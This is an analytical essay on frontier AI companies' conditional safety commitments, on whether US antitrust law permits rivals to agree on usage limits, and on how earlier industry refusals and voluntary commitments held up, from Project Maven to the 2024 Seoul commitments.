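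Before the rewrite of 24 February 2026, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors lagged behind. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections as unconditional commitments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This reasoning follows the logic of a stag hunt. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

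Three of the policy's commitments depend on rivals. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect the balance of power. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary.

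The remaining commitment has the easiest condition to meet and imposes the weakest duty. It applies when a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has no comparable trigger in the relevant passage. It says that some protections work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A company could use this argument for collective action to urge rivals to join, or to explain why it had not acted alone.

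| | What triggers the clause | Who judges | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Permits looser safeguards, within limits |
| Anthropic, when it leads | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | Requires restraint while the lead lasts |
| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | All rivals at that level can show that risk is contained | Anthropic | Requires it to match them, with delay if needed |
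| Anthropic, when one rival does better | A rival adopts a much better protection at a similar cost | Anthropic | Requires an effort, but not delay |
| Google DeepMind | No specific event | Nobody named | Explains the need for collective action |

The default matters most when a company cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Under Anthropic's old policy, strong protections stayed in place when the company was uncertain. The new policy requires "clear" or "strong" evidence before an extra duty applies, so uncertainty leaves Anthropic with fewer duties. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information it needs. Williams and Freund still thought the rewrite was better than keeping a promise the company would not have honoured. They noted that the old exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own model added little risk. OpenAI's clause creates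 the same incentive.

Neither design would have protected a shared usage limit in February 2026, because one unwilling firm is enough to defeat either. xAI's acceptance of the government's terms would have permitted the other firms to relax their limits under a clause like OpenAI's, and would have prevented the duty from arising under a promise like Anthropic's to match careful rivals.

Anthropic treated the two kinds of restraint differently. On the day it published the rewrite, Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum, and two days later the company refused alone. These decisions are more consistent than they look, because Anthropic believed that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead, while refusing the Pentagon could at least keep its own model out of uses it considered unsafe or wrong.

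Unilateral steps may also lead other firms to follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterward. Anthropic also committed on its own to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six firms signed it. The order of events fits Amodei's account, but as Anthropic's chief executive he is not a neutral witness to its influence, and the government was also pushing for similar steps.

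*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The Responsible Scaling Policy allows such a pause even when none of its conditions that depend on rivals applies. Rivals may follow if customers and recruits reward the decision. To adopt the same usage limit, rivals would also have to turn down work that a government was offering them.

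## Whether competition law allows firms to agree on limits

Competing firms must deal with one another to set up a pact, a penalty for leaving it or a third party to collect their promises, and competition law restricts those dealings. In February 2026, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged OpenAI and Google to "act collectively" with Anthropic and reject the Pentagon's demand. It argued that because only a few frontier models exist, their makers have leverage if they act together. In antitrust terms, this is a proposal for competing sellers to use their combined market power against a customer.

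### What counts as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law since 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the court will not consider any justification for it. These include price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up customers and, usually, agreements to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have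 achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction.

A violation can be a crime, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Anyone whose business or property suffers can also sue for three times the loss. That includes the federal government when it is the injured customer, so the buyer that a pact was meant to restrain could sue the firms that made it.

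Section 1 does not apply to a decision that a firm makes on its own, even if it knows what its rivals have decided and does the same. Four suppliers that each read Anthropic's public statement and each refused the Pentagon's terms for their own reasons would break no law. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint that relied on parallel conduct alone. But courts can infer an unwritten agreement from parallel conduct combined with other evidence, such as private meetings or behaviour that would have hurt each firm had it acted alone.

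In a stag hunt, a firm benefits from refusing only if its rivals refuse too, so several simultaneous refusals could look like evidence of a private understanding. Anthropic's refusal would be easy to defend, because the company went ahead with it after xAI had already accepted.

### Joint refusals before the Supreme Court

In 1983, the private lawyers who defended poor people accused of crimes in Washington, D.C., earned $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it. About 100 lawyers did most of this work. They agreed to take no new appointments until the city paid more, and about 90% of them followed through. Within two weeks, officials feared that the criminal courts would break down, and the city raised the rate to $35.

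In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that this boycott was illegal per se. The Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low and that defendants got better lawyers afterwards, but this did not change the outcome because the lawyers' immediate aim was to raise the price of their own services.

The facts resemble an AI pact in that a small group of specialised sellers faced one government buyer that needed them urgently, and they refused to work until it changed its terms. But firms in a pact on surveillance or weapons would not be asking for more money, and they might earn less because of the pact. This removes the simplest reason for calling it illegal per se.

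A pact that does not set prices could still violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which also covers agreements about output and quality, because the firms would gain from not undercutting one another. The firms would need to persuade a court that they valued the limit itself and were not simply escaping competition over contract terms.

A safety argument is unlikely to be enough to make an agreement between competitors lawful. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. In 1978, the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition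 was good for the public.

AI firms that agreed on a usage limit would still compete on price and performance, so their agreement would restrict competition less directly than the engineers' rule did. But the Court's reasoning extended beyond prices. If the firms argued that competition for Pentagon contracts was dangerous because it destroyed limits on weapons, they would be making much the same argument as the engineers, which the Court rejected.

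*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is a closer match because the agreement was not directly about price. A group of dentists refused to send insurers the patient X-rays they wanted for checking claims. The dentists said that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would make bad decisions about patients' care. The Court declined to call the refusal illegal per se, but found it illegal after a short rule-of-reason analysis because the dentists had agreed to withhold a service that their customers wanted. A shared usage limit also withholds something the customer wants because the sellers fear how it will be used, so this is probably the most damaging precedent for an AI pact.

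The firms' best precedent is *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In 1966, Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand desegregation and equal treatment. Mississippi's courts held the boycotters liable for the merchants' losses. The Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott, because a state's power to regulate business did not let it ban a peaceful boycott aimed at political change.

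An AI pact against mass surveillance could have a political aim, as the Port Gibson boycott did. But those boycotters were customers who gained no business advantage, while AI firms would be refusing to compete in their own market. The Court distinguished the trial lawyers from the Port Gibson boycotters because the lawyers wanted an economic advantage for themselves. It has never squarely decided whether competing sellers may jointly refuse a customer for purely political reasons.

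Political motives do not always protect a refusal to work. Also in 1982, the Court held that American dockworkers had broken federal labour law by refusing to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan, although they wanted nothing for themselves. Labour law has its own rules on boycotts, so the case is a warning to AI firms rather than a direct precedent.

Firms have much stronger protection when they jointly ask the government for a new law. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to such a campaign, even if its purpose was to weaken competitors, unless it was a sham. The trial lawyers claimed the same protection and lost because they had restrained trade themselves to get the law they wanted, whereas the railroads had asked for a law that would restrain it. AI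 firms can therefore jointly ask Congress to ban a use of their models, but jointly withholding the models until Congress did so would be much riskier.

### Five ways to coordinate

No court has ruled on a joint usage limit for AI, so the ratings below are inferences from these and similar cases.

| Form of coordination | Would section 1 treat it as an agreement? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Signed pact | Yes | High |
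| Matching public statements | Not if each firm decides alone | Low, but higher if the promises are conditional |
| Exchange of contract terms | Often | Moderate, and high for future plans |
| Standards body | Usually | Fairly low for voluntary definitions, high for a duty to refuse customers |
| Joint request for legislation | Yes, but the petitioning rule protects it | Very low |

The firms in a signed pact would want a court to use the rule of reason, but under that rule an effective pact is harder to defend than an ineffective one. If the Pentagon can buy from enough capable suppliers outside the pact, the agreement probably does little harm to competition, but it also fails to constrain the Pentagon. If the pact includes enough firms to constrain the Pentagon, its success is evidence of the market power that a plaintiff needs to prove.

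Matching public statements are much safer if each firm makes its own decision and gives its own reasons. Conditional promises are riskier because a rival that acts on one could seem to be accepting an offer. In 2004, Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a public call how it would respond if its only major rival helped to end their price war. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose powers extend beyond section 1, treated this as an illegal invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A promise about surveillance is easier to defend because it does not concern prices and because customers, employees and voters have good reason to want to hear it.

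Public talk of restraint can be followed by a lawsuit. In early September 2026, Amodei asked for antitrust permission to let rivals coordinate a slower pace of AI development. By 21 September, AP had reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that a new suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI, potentially harming paid subscribers. These are only allegations, but responding to them costs money.

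Courts usually judge information exchanges among competitors under the rule of reason. The legal risk is greater when there are few sellers and they discuss prices or future plans. Publishing a clause that a firm has already signed is therefore safer than privately telling a rival which terms the firm plans to refuse. Bidders for many fixed-price federal contracts must also certify that they have not tried to restrict competition by consulting competitors about their prices or whether they intend to bid. This requirement does not automatically apply to the four AI firms' Other Transaction Agreements.

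A standards body could define "mass surveillance" or set a test for how reliable a model must be before it controls a weapon. Each supplier could then decide for itself whether to use the standard. The process must be fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a standard that would have allowed plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court held that the petitioning rule did not protect them. A 2004 law gives standards organisations rule-of-reason treatment, and limits damages to actual losses if they notify the government, but these protections do not cover the companies that take part. If the body required its members to turn away customers that rejected the standard, courts would probably treat that requirement much like a signed pact.

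The safest choice is for firms to jointly ask Congress for legislation. Jointly asking the Pentagon for better contract terms is riskier because courts disagree about whether the petitioning rule protects a company's efforts to influence public bodies as buyers of its product. A federal appeals court in Boston held in 1970 that it does not, but other courts have disagreed. OpenAI avoided this problem in February by acting alone when it asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms.

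### Guidance and proposals for a safe harbour

*AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) reviews proposals for cooperation between AI companies, mainly under EU competition law, and suggests ways to reduce the legal risk. EU law can exempt an agreement that promotes technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. This gives firms a more explicit defence than section 1 of the US Sherman Act does, although a limit that protects citizens from their own government does not obviously benefit consumers in the required sense.

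Felstead studied an agreement to pause development when a model shows dangerous capabilities. A firm that pauses alone faces little legal risk, but a formal agreement to pause might be illegal per se as a limit on output. Separate contracts between each firm and the same auditor are easier to defend, but they still tie one firm's output to another's test results. A usage limit run by a shared auditor would raise the same problem if one supplier's breach released the others from the limit or restricted them.

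American firms have had little official guidance. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. ProMarket reports that the agencies began a joint inquiry into a replacement in February 2026. CEI, a free-market research group, was among those asking for guidance on AI safety and security. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

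Existing statutes do not help much with usage limits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research, but it excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives them an antitrust defence. That defence does not help suppliers that want to refuse the government's terms, because the government has to sponsor the agreement.

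Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to create a safe harbour on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information about listed AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's release, deployment or use in order to reduce those risks, as long as they notified the Justice Department beforehand. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for that purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the listed risks overall.

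The permission to limit "use" could cover a shared red line, but only if it addresses a listed risk. The list covers misuse by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, dangerous self-improvement and unauthorised access. Suppliers might argue that an unreliable autonomous weapon creates a loss of control, but it would be much harder to fit surveillance of Americans by an American agency into any of these categories. Firms that also wanted to protect civil liberties or their own reputations might fail the exclusive-purpose test.

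Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). So does the America First Policy Institute, which published Thayer's criticism of suppliers that reserve control over lawful military uses. A group can evidently support joint defence against Chinese espionage without supporting joint limits on the Pentagon. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill.

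### The case against an exemption

Critics fear that an exemption would mainly protect the largest companies. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later described the companies' request as an attempt to protect their market position (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

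Even a sincere safety rule could reduce competition. If, hypothetically, the leading suppliers agreed on safeguards that cost each firm $50 million a year, a company with billions in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up might have to leave the market. Executives who meet to discuss limits can also discuss prices.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption from competition law, though many wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that if safety could justify less competition, people would soon ask enforcers to weigh many other social goals against competition. These experts were discussing a slowdown in development, but the same objections apply to usage limits.

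Joint limits on government work also raise a democratic objection. When one supplier refuses, the government can buy elsewhere. A joint refusal is meant to take that choice away, so a few chief executives could together decide what an elected government may do. The trial lawyers' boycott shows how quickly a small group can force a government to respond. Depending on its wording, an exemption that protected a pact against mass surveillance might also protect a pact to withhold AI from tax inspectors who audit technology companies.

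The firms could reply that a joint refusal leaves the government's legal powers intact, since Congress can still compel supply or pay for a public model. But those remedies take time, and a military that already depends on the suppliers might not be able to wait. This makes an exemption for usage limits harder to justify than one for sharing security warnings, particularly since the firms are free to jointly ask Congress for a law.

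### How legal uncertainty weakens a commitment

Firms are more likely to keep a commitment when breaking it carries a penalty, but they cannot count on a court to enforce a penalty in an agreement that may be illegal. Suppose a firm gets 4 for keeping a limit and 10 for breaking it, and every member leaves a deposit of 7 with a third party, which it loses if it breaks the limit. A firm that breaks the limit then gets only 3, which is less than it would get for keeping it. If there is only a 50% chance that a court will let the third party keep the deposit, the expected penalty falls to 3.5 and breaking the limit is worth 6.5. The deposit would then have to exceed 12 to deter firms from breaking the limit.

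The deposit agreement would also be written evidence against everyone who signed it. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, which are commitment, notification, verification and penalties, also help prove that competitors made an agreement. Firms that avoid these features to reduce their legal risk can only make public promises that any of them can withdraw.

The law can reward the firm that defects. Under the Justice Department's leniency policy, the first company to report a criminal cartel can avoid prosecution, and it may owe only actual damages in civil suits. Prosecutors might never treat an agreement on usage limits as a crime, but if they did, a defector could take the Pentagon's contract and then report the firms that had honored the agreement.

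Doubt about what competition law allows can stop firms from cooperating even when a court would have permitted it. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, argues that most of the harm comes from collaborations that firms narrow, delay or abandon. OpenAI's reported reluctance to consult Anthropic about contract terms in February is one example. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He said its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which a company trains a model on a rival's outputs, and had not discussed how to counter it.

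Much of this evidence comes from AI companies and supporters of an exemption. The article's two writers, for example, helped develop the proposal behind the Schiff–Banks bill. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. Evan Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that firms have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Some firms may find antitrust law a convenient excuse. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

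Firms could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed agreement. These reviews often take months, and a favourable letter would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Suppliers seeking a favourable letter for a joint limit on Pentagon work would also be asking the department that defends the Pentagon against Anthropic in court.

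## How earlier industry commitments held up

Companies refused government work and made safety promises alongside their rivals long before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In three well-known refusals, Google left a programme that analysed drone footage, three technology companies limited sales of facial recognition to police, and drug makers stopped supplying drugs for executions. Competitors have also made commitments about screening DNA orders, managing AI risks and, in December 2026, handling newly found weaknesses in cryptography.

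| Case | Capable suppliers | Substitutes | Could outsiders see a breach? | The buyer's countermoves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | At least 4 | Rivals' image-analysis tools | Partly; Google had worked out of sight, through a contractor | Gave the work to other firms | Google left and the programme grew |
| Police facial recognition, 2020 | Dozens | Specialist vendors' software | Partly | Kept buying from the specialists | Limits lasted for years, but police kept the technology |
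| Execution drugs, from 2011 | One or a few per drug | Other drugs, pharmacy-made copies, other methods | Rarely, once states had secrecy laws | Secrecy, new sources, new methods | Makers held firm; some states stopped for years and others adapted |
| DNA-order screening, 2009 | 5 firms with about 80% of capacity | Firms outside the group | Only by placing test orders | None; big customers had reason to want screening | The stricter standard won, but screening has gaps |
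| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 signatories | Developers that did not sign | Partly, from what firms disclose | None; the government wanted the promises | Average score of 53% on public evidence |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 signatories | Developers that did not sign | Yes for publishing a policy, rarely for following it | None; governments wanted the promises | 12 published full policies |
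| Cryptography statement, 2026 | At least 3 | Foreign laboratories | Hardly at all | None; officials reportedly wanted more restraint | Too early to tell |

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone video with software. Google signed an 18-month contract that September. According to The Intercept (2018), Google tried to conceal its role by working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. The contract became public in March 2018. Several employees resigned (The Intercept, 2019), and almost 4,000 signed a petition against the work (Silicon UK). On 1 June, Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, 2018).

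Google gave up Maven work that it had expected to grow to $250 million a year, The Intercept found. Its executives had played the contract down as a $9 million job.

The Pentagon had alternatives to Google for Project Maven. Microsoft, Amazon and IBM had all reportedly wanted the project when Google won it, according to Android Authority. The Pentagon needed only one of these four capable suppliers, so only a refusal by all four would have stopped the project. Microsoft took on related work worth about $30 million in 2019, and Amazon took on about $20 million worth in 2020, Data Center Dynamics reports. Palantir was also working on Maven by December 2019, according to The Next Web (2019), which notes that Palantir's founder Peter Thiel had called Google's withdrawal tantamount to treason. Palantir has benefited most. In May 2024 the Army gave it a contract of up to $480 million for the Maven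 Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on internal documents and interviews, described the Defense Department as "reeling" from Google's exit and struggling to plan how to win over Silicon Valley. Officials had learned that they could lose a supplier if its engineers objected to the work, which may be one reason they later wanted several. It is not publicly known whether the analysis of drone footage fell behind schedule.

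After Maven, Google adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*), before its classified deal of 2026.

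Nolan also explains why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs across the industry also weakened workers' bargaining position. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues did not know about the new deal because the company never announced it to them. Google's original limit depended on pressure from its staff, and over eight years the company removed some of their means of applying it.

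### Police facial recognition

In June 2020, as Americans protested against the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their facial-recognition business within four days. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its product, Rekognition, and said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights.

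These promises were only loosely similar, and none depended on what the other companies did. IBM gave up a product, Amazon set an end date for its ban, and Microsoft set a condition that only Congress could meet. In May 2021, Amazon extended its ban indefinitely.

The promises also required the companies to give up little business. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments, and Amazon had few publicly known police customers. The main police vendors were specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which all stayed in the market. A federal laboratory's study, published six months before the promises, had tested 189 facial-recognition algorithms from 99 developers, so a police department that lost Amazon's Rekognition had plenty of alternatives. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that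 20 of the 42 agencies with law-enforcement officers it surveyed owned or used such systems. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for American police. That is the company's own figure, but nobody has suggested that police ran short of the technology.

Later disputes concerned what the promises covered. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million British government contract for a biometrics system that would include face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 letter because the system was neither a general-purpose product nor a tool for mass surveillance. In January 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images and video. Amazon's ban covered face comparison by police in criminal investigations, but Rekognition can also find objects such as weapons, so a rival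 could not have told from the entry alone whether the FBI's project broke Amazon's ban.

The companies may still have influenced the debate. Boston banned city use of facial recognition later that month and Portland followed in September, although San Francisco had already done so in 2019, before any of the three companies acted. A city ban stops a police department from using the technology no matter which company sells it, which the companies' own limits could not do.

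### Drugs for executions

Drug makers came closest to cutting off a government's supply. Until 2011, most American states that carried out lethal injections used sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic, as the first drug. Hospira was its only approved American manufacturer. It had planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities insisted that none of the drug be used in executions. Hospira could not guarantee this, and in January 2011 it stopped making the drug.

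States tried to import thiopental and then switched to pentobarbital, a sedative made by the Danish company Lundbeck. In July 2011 Lundbeck required its distributors to keep the drug from prisons that carried out executions. The European Union added export controls that December. Other companies followed, and when Pfizer tightened its distribution rules in May 2016, campaigners said that every approved manufacturer of a potential execution drug had blocked sales for that purpose. Most of the companies wrote similar restrictions into their own contracts with distributors under pressure from campaigners, investors and European governments, but they had not signed a pact with one another.

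Texas and other states got around these refusals partly by turning to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and do not need federal approval for each product. Texas uses five grams of pentobarbital per execution and executed 16 people in 2013. At that rate it needs about 80 grams a year, plus reserves. One small pharmacy can make that amount, so a state needed only one willing pharmacist, even if every large manufacturer refused.

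In October 2013 a Houston-area pharmacy asked Texas to return the pentobarbital it had supplied for executions, after its name became public and drew hostile attention. Texas kept the drug. Earlier that year, Georgia had made the identity of its suppliers a "confidential state secret". The Death Penalty Information Center, a research group often critical of how states use the death penalty, counted 13 states that passed new secrecy laws about executions between 2011 and 2018. Secrecy made defecting less risky for a firm because it made it harder for customers, campaigners and other companies to punish the firm.

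States also switched drugs, with Florida, Oklahoma and others using midazolam, a weaker sedative. In 2014 Clayton Lockett died 43 minutes after his execution began in Oklahoma, and Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die in Arizona. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed Oklahoma to keep using the drug. Some manufacturers went to court to defend their restrictions. In July 2018 Alvogen persuaded a Nevada judge to halt an execution because the state had allegedly obtained the company's midazolam by deception.

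States also responded by paying more for drugs. The Guardian reported in 2021 that Arizona had spent $1.5 million on an order of pentobarbital. Other states adopted methods that needed no drugs. Utah brought back the firing squad as a fallback in 2015, and Alabama carried out the first execution by nitrogen gas in January 2024.

The refusals affected executions in some states. South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024. Officials said they could not get the drugs, and the state resumed only after a 2023 secrecy law helped it find a supplier. Ohio has postponed every execution since July 2018. Governor Mike DeWine warned that drug companies might stop selling the state medicines for patients if it used their products to kill prisoners. Such a link between markets can make a threat stronger, and it appears to have influenced Ohio, which could not be sure of getting the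 drugs any other way.

National figures are harder to interpret. Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021, then rose above 40 in 2025. But they had already fallen by almost half between 1999 and 2009, while thiopental was still available, because courts were imposing fewer death sentences and public opinion was changing. The pandemic also delayed executions in 2020 and 2021. The drug makers' restrictions probably sped up the decline and certainly made executions slower and more expensive to arrange, but executions rose again while the restrictions were still in place.

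### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA-synthesis companies build genetic material to a customer's design, which could include parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 competing groups of companies disagreed about how carefully to check orders. A mostly German trade association had drafted a code under which software would compare each order with known genes and a human expert would examine suspicious matches. That summer two large competitors, DNA2.0 in California and Geneart in Germany, proposed checking orders by computer against a fixed list of dangerous sequences. This would have saved the cost of the experts but could have missed a threat not on the list.

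The cheaper standard lost, even though a firm that adopted it could undercut its more careful rivals, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The German-led association adopted its code on 3 November. On 19 November, DNA2.0, Geneart and three other companies launched the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol included human review. The five said they had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

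Stephen Maurer, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked with the association, has argued that commercial pressure made private standards of this kind possible. Large drug companies buy a lot of DNA and would suffer from the public reaction if someone misused it, so they had reason to prefer careful suppliers. Their preference lowered *D*, the payoff from defecting in the earlier example. Critical press coverage and the prospect of government guidance also pushed the suppliers towards the stricter option.

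The consortium still exists and has grown, so this commitment has lasted, but it is less clear how well it works. In a 2024 study with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, ordered them from 38 suppliers, and received them from 36. A buyer would still need skill to assemble a virus from the fragments, but the methods of evasion were simple, and the result is poor for a system meant to stop people who try to evade it.

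The screening commitment also doesn't cover firms that never joined it. A supplier can save money by not checking orders, and a malicious customer needs only one such supplier. In 2024 the White House tried to close this gap by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise that requirement.

### The White House commitments of 2023

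On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* welcomed the commitments for covering the most advanced models in particular. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple joined in July 2024, but xAI did not sign. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and report publicly on what their models could do.

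In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from the companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September 2023.

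The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest scores, with 11 of the 16 companies receiving zero. The paper gives two averages, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits its company scores. Three companies received the highest score, 66.7%. The other two can have earned at most one of the three points each, which gives an average of 16.7%.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and a firm has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. High scores can also mislead. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images averaged 92%, but half the companies made no such models, and many therefore met it without doing anything.

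The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models would have scored well without making them. All 16 companies earned a point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. The White House set up no system to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they have done, partly to reveal whether signing made any difference.

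### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies each promised to publish, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, a policy for managing severe risks. Four more signed later. Each company was to set out what level of risk would be intolerable and what it would do if a model approached that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

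Publication was easy to check, and most companies complied. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had failed to honour the commitment by November 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only six companies with no policy and treats two as partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

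The published policies contain weaker commitments than the Seoul text might suggest. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure the policies' content rather than the companies' conduct, and they are not rates of compliance with the Seoul commitments, which did not require nuclear-industry standards. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so competitors had, between them, already accepted much stronger terms than a typical policy includes.

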